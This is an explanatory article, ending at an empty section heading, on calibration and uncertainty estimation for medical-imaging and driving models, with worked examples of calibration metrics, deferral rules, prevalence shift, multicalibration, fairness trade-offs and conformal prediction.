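# Uncertainty estimates and calibration in medical AI and self-driving systems, and their use with long-tailed and biased data

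## What it means for a model's confidence to be reliable

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means giving each prediction a number that indicates how far to trust it. It matters most where software has to handle every case that comes in. A program that reads scans proposes a diagnosis for each patient, easy or hard. A driving system builds a picture of the road from camera and laser readings many times a second, and the car keeps moving whether or not that picture is right. Accuracy over thousands of past cases measures how well such a system performs overall, but a doctor or a braking routine has to act on the case at hand.

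Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, described how reliable confidence estimates could be used. A car whose pedestrian detector is unsure could rely more on its other sensors for braking, and a diagnostic network could pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Neither safeguard is triggered when the model is wrong but highly confident. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, a review of 130 papers on medical imaging, call such mistakes silent errors and warn that they can lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

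### From an image to a probability

Many current systems are attention models, or transformers. A typical one cuts a chest X-ray into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. Every layer then updates each list by mixing in the other squares' lists, using weights that the layer computes from the lists themselves. The numbers for a faint shadow therefore come to depend on the ribs and vessels around it. After the last layer, the model produces one score for each class, or possible answer.

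These scores can be of any size, so a final step called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum:

p(class k) = exp(score k) / Σ exp(score j), summed over all classes j

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "normal", "pneumonia" and "tumour" become probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 84.4%.

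This arithmetic does not ensure that the 84.4% matches the real chance of being right. The probabilities always add up to one across the classes the designers listed, even for an image of an unlisted disease. Training can also inflate the figure. It adjusts the network to reduce a loss, and even after a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising the probabilities of the correct classes can reduce the loss further. Guo and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the overconfidence they measured in deep networks.

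### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. In symbols, P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p for every p. Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of cases, because hardly any two have the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so readers can easily give too much weight to a bad-looking bin with few cases.

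The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans with the following results.

| Confidence | Scans | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
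| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points too confident | 0.030 |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points too confident | 0.015 |
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 points too cautious | 0.005 |
| All | 1,000 | 830 | 83% | | 0.050 |

The ECE is 0.05. Average confidence (87%) exceeds accuracy (83%) by only four points, but the ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so underconfidence in the last bin does not cancel overconfidence in the others. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also suggest the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.05 here as well.

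Two other common measures score each prediction separately and need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong answer at 60% confidence adds 0.36, and a wrong answer at 95% adds 0.90. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. If each scan has only two possible readings, a wrong answer at 95% gives the true class a probability of 5% and adds 3.0, compared with 0.9 for a wrong answer at 60%. Over the 1,000 scans, the Brier score is 0.136 and the NLL is 0.444. The 60 wrong answers at 95% confidence are 6% of the scans but account for about 40% of each score.

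Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. The ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes its own recalibration method, points out that a classifier can reach an ECE of zero by ignoring its input and assigning every case the overall class frequencies. A low ECE alone is therefore little evidence that a model's confidence is reliable, although a very high ECE still indicates a problem.

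### Correct probabilities and useful rankings

For a confidence threshold to catch errors, wrong answers must receive lower confidence than right ones, which calibration does not guarantee. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) calls this ability discriminability and measures it with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means that every error ranks below every correct answer, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

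Imagine two models that read the same ten scans and each get eight right. Model A gives all ten answers 80% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help find the two mistakes. Model B gives the eight right answers 99% and the two wrong ones 90%. Its ECE is poor, at 0.19, but its AUC is 1, and rechecking every scan below 95% would catch both mistakes. A clinic that only wants to know which scans to recheck should prefer Model B. But Model B's 90% would badly mislead a doctor who has to weigh the chance of cancer against the risks of a biopsy.

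The ECE does not measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compares an ideal confidence, which is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, with a flat confidence that always equals the model's average accuracy. Both have an ECE of zero, although the flat confidence does not rank the answers at all.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tested constant confidence on a popular pretrained vision transformer, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They estimated a single constant on 10,000 of the photographs and used it as the model's confidence on each of the other 40,000. The model's answers did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, far below the 0.026 that temperature scaling, a standard one-number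 correction, achieved on the same images. But the NLL more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score (in a version that covers all class probabilities) rose from 0.227 to 0.275. Judged by accuracy and ECE alone, the constant-confidence version would have ranked best, even though its confidence carried no information. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little besides these two measures, though they do not dispute those papers' findings. They recommend always reporting a proper scoring rule as well.

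Conversely, a correction can fix the probabilities without improving the choice of which scans to flag. In the 1,000-scan example, replacing 95% with 90%, 80% with 75% and 60% with 65% reduces the ECE to zero, but the 600 most confident scans are still the same ones, with the same 60 errors among them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes the general point that any correction that keeps the order of the cases leaves the choice of which cases to answer unchanged. Brier score and NLL depend on both calibration and ranking, so an improvement in either score alone doesn't show which of the two improved.

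### Answering some cases and passing on the rest

Selective prediction uses the ranking by having the model answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstain otherwise. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. The share of cases the model answers is its answer rate. Most papers call this "coverage", which can be confused with the term's meaning in conformal prediction, a method that produces sets of possible answers. There, coverage means how often the set contains the true answer. In deferral, a person or another system takes over the cases on which the model abstains.

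With a confidence threshold of 90%, the model in the example answers 600 of the 1,000 scans and gets 540 right. Accuracy on answered cases rises from 83% to 90%, at an answer rate of 60%. The other 400 scans go to a radiologist. The model would have read 290 of those (72.5%) correctly, so deferral reduces total errors only if the radiologist does better than that on what are presumably the harder scans. The 60 errors the model made at 95% confidence remain, because those scans are not sent to the radiologist.

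Varying the threshold produces a risk curve, which shows the error rate among answered cases at each answer rate. In this example, the error rate is 10% when the model answers 60% of cases, 15% when it answers 90% and 17% when it answers all of them. The area under this curve (AURC) is the error rate averaged over all answer rates, so lower is better. If scans with equal confidence are ordered at random, the AURC here is about 0.115. A perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.015 and a random one 0.17, so ranking by this model's confidence achieves only about a third of the possible improvement over a random ranking.

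*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) proposed AURC as the main metric because it reflects both how often a classifier errs and how well its confidence singles out the errors. Some of the same researchers later described a flaw in it in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). Each point on the curve is the number of errors divided by the number of answered cases, so when few cases are answered, a few confident mistakes raise the average disproportionately. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides by all cases. At the 90% threshold in the example, this gives 60 errors in 1,000 scans, or 6%, instead of 60 in the 600 answered, or 10%. On a benchmark with six datasets and 13 ways of computing confidence, switching to AUGRC changed the ranking of the methods on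 five of the datasets.

Confident mistakes may deserve extra weight in a hospital because nobody rechecks them, but that weight should come from an estimate of the harm, not from a side effect of averaging. A hospital runs its system at one threshold, so it needs the error rate at that threshold. Areas under curves are mainly useful for comparing methods.

How much better could the flags be? With 830 right answers available, an ideal ranking at an answer rate of 60% would let through no errors at all, against the 10% in the example. Rabanser and Papernot call this shortfall the selective classification gap and prove an upper bound on it with five parts:

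- noise in the labels, which no model can remove
- the limits of the classifier itself
- ranking error
- chance variation in a finite test set
- a remainder for imperfect training and for differences between training and test data

A better confidence score mostly helps with the ranking part. The two authors concede that the parts interact, so a shortfall doesn't always have a single identifiable cause. But the list explains why a hospital could buy a better uncertainty method and see little change if its main problem is ambiguous images or a weak classifier.

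### Two kinds of uncertainty, and whether anyone can separate them

Low confidence can have different causes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the usual distinction with two questions: whether a flipped coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be 50% confident in either answer to both questions. A dictionary would settle the second, but nothing can settle the first in advance. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge that more relevant data would reduce.

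In medicine, a tumour with a blurred edge is a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Lambert and colleagues note that expert raters can draw very different outlines around the same tumour. A scan from a hospital with different machines, or of a disease absent from the training data, raises epistemic uncertainty. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of perception in automated driving, lists fog, snow, distance and partly hidden objects as aleatoric sources, and object types missing from the training data as an epistemic source.

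Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty would help people decide what to do next. According to a tutorial from Creatis-Myriad, a medical-imaging research group, high aleatoric uncertainty means that the image is ambiguous and another test may help the clinician, while high epistemic uncertainty means that the model may fail on this input. A self-driving car could slow down in fog. A developer who finds that the model was trained on too few images of wheelchairs could collect more.

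A single softmax probability cannot make the distinction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show why with coins again: a coin that is certainly fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both yield a probability of one half. The standard remedy is to consider several models that fit the training data about equally well and to split their combined uncertainty in two:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement among the models

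Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Researchers usually treat the average entropy of the models' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between models, measured by mutual information, as epistemic uncertainty. If two models both give a 50% probability of a tumour, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the uncertainty is all epistemic.

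Experts disagree about this last case. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a review of conflicting definitions, uses nearly the same example. Under the disagreement formula, a belief split between 0% and 100% has the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. Another school measures epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, so it is close to zero here because only two remain. A third school measures it by distance from the training data, so the answer depends on that distance.

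Aleatoric uncertainty has no firm boundary either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when one feature is measured but separate when a second is added. The second feature, which in a hospital might be a blood test, removes ambiguity that looked irreducible, but it requires a larger model that needs more data. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two terms are used for too many distinct quantities. They show that the average-entropy term only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that the estimate can be far off with a finite dataset. They prefer to start from the decision at stake and the loss from getting it wrong, and ask how much new data would reduce the expected loss.

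These disagreements matter in practice because the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mostly behave alike. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, computed both for twelve methods on ImageNet. For every method, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both rank the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but they estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that neither of two common approaches separates the two kinds, and recommends careful testing in the specific setting before any high-stakes use. Network size may add to the problem, since *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier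 findings that the epistemic part can vanish as networks grow.

Mucsányi and colleagues, however, reduced the correlation to 0.15 by replacing the formula with two unrelated scores, one measuring distance from the training data and the other an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 datasets from real inputs and artificial outcomes so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty and compare 17 methods with it. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, a way of modelling which functions could plausibly have produced the data, came closest. Most of the others tracked the spread among plausible models but missed the systematic error of the model in use, so a model too simple for its task can be wrong even when its estimated epistemic uncertainty is very low. The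 datasets were tables of numbers, and it is unclear how far the ranking of methods applies to scans or street scenes.

The dispute matters less for deciding whether to flag a case than the amount of debate suggests, since any score that ranks errors below correct answers is enough. It matters a good deal for deciding what to do with a flagged case, because most current methods can't support a claim that more data would help or that the image is ambiguous.

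### Rare cases, biased data and changed conditions

All the measures above are averages, so they can hide large errors in small groups. Medical and driving data are typically long-tailed: a few common classes (the head) supply most of the examples, and many rare classes (the tail) have very few each. A hospital's archive contains mostly common findings and only a handful of cases of some diseases, and a driving dataset contains far more cars than overturned trailers. Suppose that 20 of the 600 scans at 95% confidence show a rare tumour and that the model reads only 10 of them correctly. For patients with that tumour, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 45 points. The ECE is still 0.05 because the first row of the table already includes those 20 scans.

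Data can also be biased in three ways that need different remedies. First, they may under-represent a group, as when a collection of skin photographs includes few people with dark skin. Second, the labels may be systematically wrong. If doctors at one hospital missed a disease more often in women, the hospital's records list the women they missed as healthy. A model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct, so its calibration looks better than it is. Third, the data may link the answer to an irrelevant cue. If staff use a portable X-ray machine mainly for the sickest patients, a model can learn to recognize the machine, and its high confidence will then come from the machine rather than from signs of disease.

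Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish shifts that leave the correct label among the model's classes, such as a new scanner, a blurred image or an unfamiliar variety of a known class, from shifts that introduce a new class. In their example of a classifier for apes and bears, an unfamiliar breed of ape is the first kind of shift, and a meerkat is the second because neither label is correct. Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognize inputs unlike anything in the training data. This differs from catching errors, since a model may classify an unusual image correctly and misclassify an ordinary one. Jaeger and colleagues therefore want researchers to test such detectors against the classifier's actual mistakes.

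Distribution shift worsens a model's ranking of cases by confidence as well as its probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on photographs with increasing levels of artificial corruption and on tissue slides from a hospital system that was not in the training data. The stronger the shift, the further accuracy on answered cases fell below what an ideal ranking would achieve, and holding back the least confident cases no longer left mainly easy ones.

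## What theory says about rare cases, biased data and guarantees

The simplest distribution shift is a change in how common each class is. This can happen when a model trained on one hospital's archive is used at a clinic that sees far more of a disease, or when developers add extra examples of a rare disease to the training data. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect on the correct probabilities, as long as the disease looks the same in the training data and at the clinic.

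### How class frequencies enter a probability

For a disease that a patient either has or does not have, Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

P(disease | scan) / P(healthy | scan) = [P(scan | disease) / P(scan | healthy)] × [P(disease) / P(healthy)]

The likelihood ratio, in the first brackets, measures how much more often such a scan comes from a patient with the disease than from a healthy one. The prior odds, in the second brackets, depend only on how common the disease is. If the likelihood ratio is the same in two places, dividing one place's equation by the other's removes it:

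new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a model trained on data where 1% of patients have a disease gives a new patient a 30% chance of having it. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If the patient comes from a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the prior odds are 20/80 instead of 1/99, which is 24.75 times as high. Multiplying the model's odds by 24.75 gives 10.6, or a probability of about 91%. Without this correction, the model would classify the patient as healthy with 70% confidence.

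The correction also changes which cases are most uncertain. A scan with a 4% chance of disease at the old frequency has a 51% chance at the new one, but the uncorrected model calls it healthy with 96% confidence. A clinic that uses this model and reviews the least confident answers would therefore send the 30% scan to a doctor first, even though that scan is now a fairly safe diagnosis of disease.

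Conversely, a model overestimates the probability of rare cases when its training data contain too many of them. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes this as the more common situation, because researchers often recruit patients and healthy controls separately or resample their data to balance the classes. If half the training cases had the disease and the model gives a probability of 90%, the correct probability in a population where 1% have the disease is about 8%.

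With more than two classes, *Shift Happens* (2021) adjusts for new class frequencies by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then dividing by the total. For a softmax model, this means adding a separate constant to each class's score. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it divides all the scores by the same number. In a two-class problem, for example, it always leaves a probability of 50% at 50%.

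Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this on 30 medical image tasks. They moved from balanced test data to sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling did not prevent it. Adding a constant for each class, fitted with weights for the expected frequencies, kept the error close to zero. Because the test sets were resampled from the same data, only the class frequencies changed. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but it can't be used to estimate how often real hospitals differ in class frequencies alone. Godau and colleagues also found that only one of 53 papers using these datasets mentioned recalibration.

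A clinic can take the new frequencies from medical records or estimate them from the model's outputs on unlabelled cases. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), expectation-maximization, one of the two main ways to make this estimate, needs a calibrated classifier. The correction itself also needs one, because it magnifies small errors in the model's probabilities. If the 4% in the example should have been 2%, the corrected probability would be 34% instead of 51%.

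### When the disease does not look the same

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider the same-appearance assumption reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the signs and only its frequency varies. They exclude settings where the measured features lead to the outcome, as is often the case when predicting the time until an event.

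Diagnosis can violate the assumption as well. Patients in a hospital clinic often have advanced disease, while a family doctor sees early and borderline cases, which are easier to mistake for good health. Epidemiologists call the resulting change in test performance the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study that compared hospital patients with controls from another clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of people without one. In a study of the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% infection rate would conclude from the first study that a positive result means a 78% chance of infection, and from the second that it means a 50% chance. Both calculations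 use the correct prevalence, but they give different answers because the likelihood ratio of a positive result is about 32 in the first study and 9 in the second.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also give a real example, an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower blood pressure. For images, *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) reports that correcting for class frequencies does not always help.

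Papers on long-tailed data make different assumptions about what changes between training and use. *Long-tailed Classification from a Bayesian-decision-theory Perspective* (Li and Zhang, 2023) assumes that only the class frequencies differ, so the correction above applies. *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* (Chen and Su, 2023) assumes that the probability of each label given the input stays fixed, so the 30% in the example should stay at 30%. When class frequencies change, both assumptions can hold only if the input leaves no doubt about which of the affected classes is correct. Scans often leave doubt, so the choice of assumption can determine whether a patient's estimated probability is 30% or 91%.

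### Why a good average can hide a bad subgroup

As with the rare tumour earlier, a large error in a small group barely changes the ECE. If a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients and the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 points for them, the group can add at most 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. It can even add nothing, because the ECE averages the gaps within each bin before taking absolute values. If the group is spread evenly over the bins and the model is about two points underconfident for everyone else, the errors cancel.

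Measuring the group separately helps, but small groups give noisy results. A test set of 1,000 scans would include about 50 from this group. Dividing them evenly into ten bins leaves five scans per bin, so one extra mistake changes a bin's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Calibration within a few broad groups is a weak requirement, because a model can meet it by giving every woman the average risk for women and every man the average risk for men. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It applies to a large collection of groups, which may overlap and be quite specific, such as women over 70 with a pacemaker. In every group, each predicted probability must be within a small tolerance of the true rate among the cases that received it, apart from a small fraction of cases.

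Their method for achieving this is a repeated correction:

1. Find a group and a predicted probability at which the prediction misses the observed rate by more than the tolerance.
2. Shift those predictions to match the observed rate.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

The process has to end because every correct shift reduces the average squared error by the square of the gap times the share of patients affected. If each shift closes a gap of at least 10 points for at least 2% of patients, the error falls by at least 0.0002 each time. It starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 5,000 shifts. This also shows why multicalibration need not reduce accuracy.

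Multicalibration can require a lot of labelled data when groups are small. In a simple bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues later improve, the number of labelled cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of one over the smallest group's share. By that bound, halving the smallest group's share multiplies the data requirement by 64. Multicalibration also protects only groups that a program can identify from the available data. If the records don't contain a patient's ethnicity or anything that reveals it, the method can't check calibration by ethnicity.

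### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

One might also want a model to make mistakes equally often in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain the difficulty with weather forecasts for two cities. A forecaster gives City A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and City B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Yet on sunny days the forecast chance of rain was 80% in A and 20% in B, so A's mayor could complain of unfair treatment.

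Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is nearly unavoidable. They considered three requirements: scores are calibrated within each group, people with the condition have the same average score in every group, and people without the condition also have the same average score in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal rates of the condition or the model predicts perfectly.

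The proof is short. Let b be the share of a group that has the disease, y the average score of those who have it and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to b, so

(1 − b)x + by = b, which gives x = [b / (1 − b)] × (1 − y)

If two groups have the same x and y but different values of b, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, suppose the disease rate is 10% in one group and 30% in the other, and patients with the disease have an average score of 60% in both. Healthy patients then have an average score of 4% in the first group and 17% in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of this result, so allowing small deviations does not remove the conflict.

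They credit Chouldechova, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues, with similar results for yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model finds 80% of cases in each of two groups, and 80% of its positive answers are right in each. In a group of 1,000 patients with a 10% disease rate, it finds 80 cases and raises 20 false alarms among the 900 healthy people, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. In a group of the same size with a 30% disease rate, it finds 240 cases and raises 60 false alarms among the 700 healthy people, a rate of 8.6%.

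A model's confidence can therefore be well calibrated for two patient groups even when its error rates differ between them. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one condition over the others. The choice depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

### Chow's rule for when to defer

The consequences of errors also determine when a model should pass a case on. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Let a wrong answer cost L and a review cost R, and let p be the probability that the model is right. Answering costs (1 − p) × L on average, so deferral is cheaper when

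(1 − p) × L > R, or p < 1 − R/L

If the loss from a review (R) is a fifth of the loss from an error (L), the model should defer when its confidence is below 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same ratio to point out that the difference between a true probability of 88% and one of 96% doesn't matter, since the model should answer in both cases. The rule assumes that the review always gives the right answer. If the reviewer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected loss from deferring is R + 0.1L, and the threshold falls to 70%. In a car, braking may take the place of a review, and R then includes the risk that another car hits it from behind.

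Calibration is essential when a model's confidence is close to the threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, suppose that the loss from a review is 7% of the loss from an error. The threshold is then 93%, so the model answers the 600 scans on which it is 95% confident. But it is right on only 90% of them, so the average loss per answer is 10% of the loss from an error, and reviewing all 600 would have led to a smaller loss.

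A hospital that can't put a number on the harm of an error may instead set a maximum error rate or the number of scans its radiologists can review. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule in both cases has the same form as Chow's, which ranks cases by expected loss, answers those below a cutoff and defers those above it. A correct ranking is enough when the number of reviews is fixed, but a cutoff calculated from the harm of errors also requires correct probabilities.

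When some errors are worse than others, a single confidence threshold no longer works. Suppose the penalty is 50 for a missed cancer, 5 for a false alarm and 2 for a review. Answering "healthy" has a lower expected penalty than a review only if the chance of cancer is below 4%, and answering "cancer" only if it is above 60%. The model should therefore defer every scan in between, including one it calls healthy with 90% confidence. Li and Zhang use a similar asymmetry in long-tailed classification, with an extra penalty for mistaking a rare class for a common one.

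All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when they contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could suit tail classes, whose probabilities are estimated from the least data, but these thresholds have to be set from the same few cases.

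An uncertain disease rate turns a single threshold into a range. If a clinic knows only that between 10% and 20% of its patients have the disease, its 50% threshold corresponds to between 4% and 8% for the model trained at a 1% disease rate. Flores and colleagues suggest that calibration within such a range may be enough. But the range can lie at very low probabilities, where a model may have few positive cases to learn from.

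### Split conformal prediction

The sets of answers that conformal prediction produces come with a coverage guarantee that does not depend on correct probabilities. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 95%:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its true class, so that a high score means a bad surprise.
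3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every class whose score, again 1 minus its probability, does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration scans, the threshold is the 95th-smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the set includes every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 8%. The scan from the softmax example, with 84.4% for "normal", 11.4% for "pneumonia" and 4.2% for "tumour", gets the set {normal, pneumonia}.

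The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one population are exchangeable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The model does not have to be accurate or calibrated for this to hold, although a poor model tends to produce larger sets.

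A hospital might let the model answer when the set contains a single class and defer the other cases, but the 95% guarantee is an average over all cases and may not hold for the single-class sets. If coverage is 95% overall, and half the sets contain two classes and always include the truth, the other half include it only 90% of the time. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which distribution shift breaks, for instance when a car calibrated in summer drives through snow. Even a change in class frequencies breaks it and can lower coverage. A procedure that covers 95.4% of healthy patients and 55% of patients with a disease has 95% coverage where 1% have the disease, but 87% where 20% do.

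### Coverage for one patient, one group or one class

That example also shows that the guarantee holds on average across patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and still be right for 95% of patients overall.

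A patient would prefer a range that has a 95% chance of being right for someone with exactly their characteristics. Barber and colleagues recount earlier proofs, by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the data. When the outcome is a number and the patient's measurements are continuous, any method with such a guarantee must give ranges that are infinitely long on average. This is because the calibration data contain nobody exactly like the new patient. Without assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, no amount of data can rule out that this patient is an exception.

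Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such subgroup, they affect at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of its members. For subgroups of 1%, the overall target would be 99.95%. They proved that no method can do substantially better than this kind of solution, which can make the ranges very wide. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean or median.

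Useful guarantees remain possible for groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25, as long as the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. In classification, the natural groups are the classes. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, report that prediction sets with an overall target of 90% on ImageNet included "water jug" for only 50.8% of the images that showed one. The remedy is to set each class's threshold using only that class's calibration cases.

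Rare classes may have too few cases for this. With 18 calibration cases and a 95% target, the threshold should be the 19th smallest score (19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up), but there are only 18 scores. The threshold is then infinite, and the class goes into every set. The guarantee still holds, but it gives no information about that class. With 19 cases, the threshold is the largest score. A class needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, where α is the permitted miss rate, which is 9 cases for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives about the same minimum. To find 19 cases of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, a hospital would have to label about 19,000 randomly chosen scans.

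Nineteen is also only the minimum number of calibration cases for a finite threshold. The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, and a hospital has just one. By Ding and colleagues' formula, a class with 19 calibration cases has a 38% chance of true coverage below 95% and a 14% chance of coverage below 90%.

Many datasets fall well short of this minimum. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports a median of three held-out examples per class in one long-tailed collection of plant photographs and two in a larger collection of species. Methods for such data borrow information from similar classes or, as in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025), compromise between set size and coverage of rare classes. Borrowing weakens the guarantee. When Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues pool similar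 classes into clusters, for example, the guarantee applies to each cluster as a whole and extends to the individual classes only if their scores are similarly distributed.

### Errors in the labels

Every calculation so far assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that they address bias introduced while learning from data, not bias already in the data. No refinement of these methods can correct for systematic label errors.

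Suppose, as in the earlier case, that doctors miss a disease more often in women. Of 100 women with similar scans, 50 are ill, but the records list only 35 because the doctors missed 15. A model that fits these records perfectly gives each woman a 35% probability of disease, and a calibration test on the same kind of records finds an ECE of zero. The model also passes a multicalibration test, even with women as one of the groups. Conformal sets cover the recorded label at the guaranteed rate. More data of the same kind makes plausible models agree more closely on 35%, so estimated epistemic uncertainty falls. If doctors always miss the form of the disease that leaves only a faint shadow, the model can become almost certain that such shadows are harmless.

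This is because the records can be identical whether 35 of the 100 women are ill and the doctors found them all, or 50 are ill and the doctors missed 15. Any uncertainty estimate computed from the scans and the recorded labels is then the same in both cases. The same problem arises when the label is a stand-in for what matters, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is. To tell the two cases apart, a hospital needs evidence that does not come from the original diagnosis, such as biopsies of patients recorded as healthy or a record of who fell ill later.

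## How uncertainty is estimated in attention models

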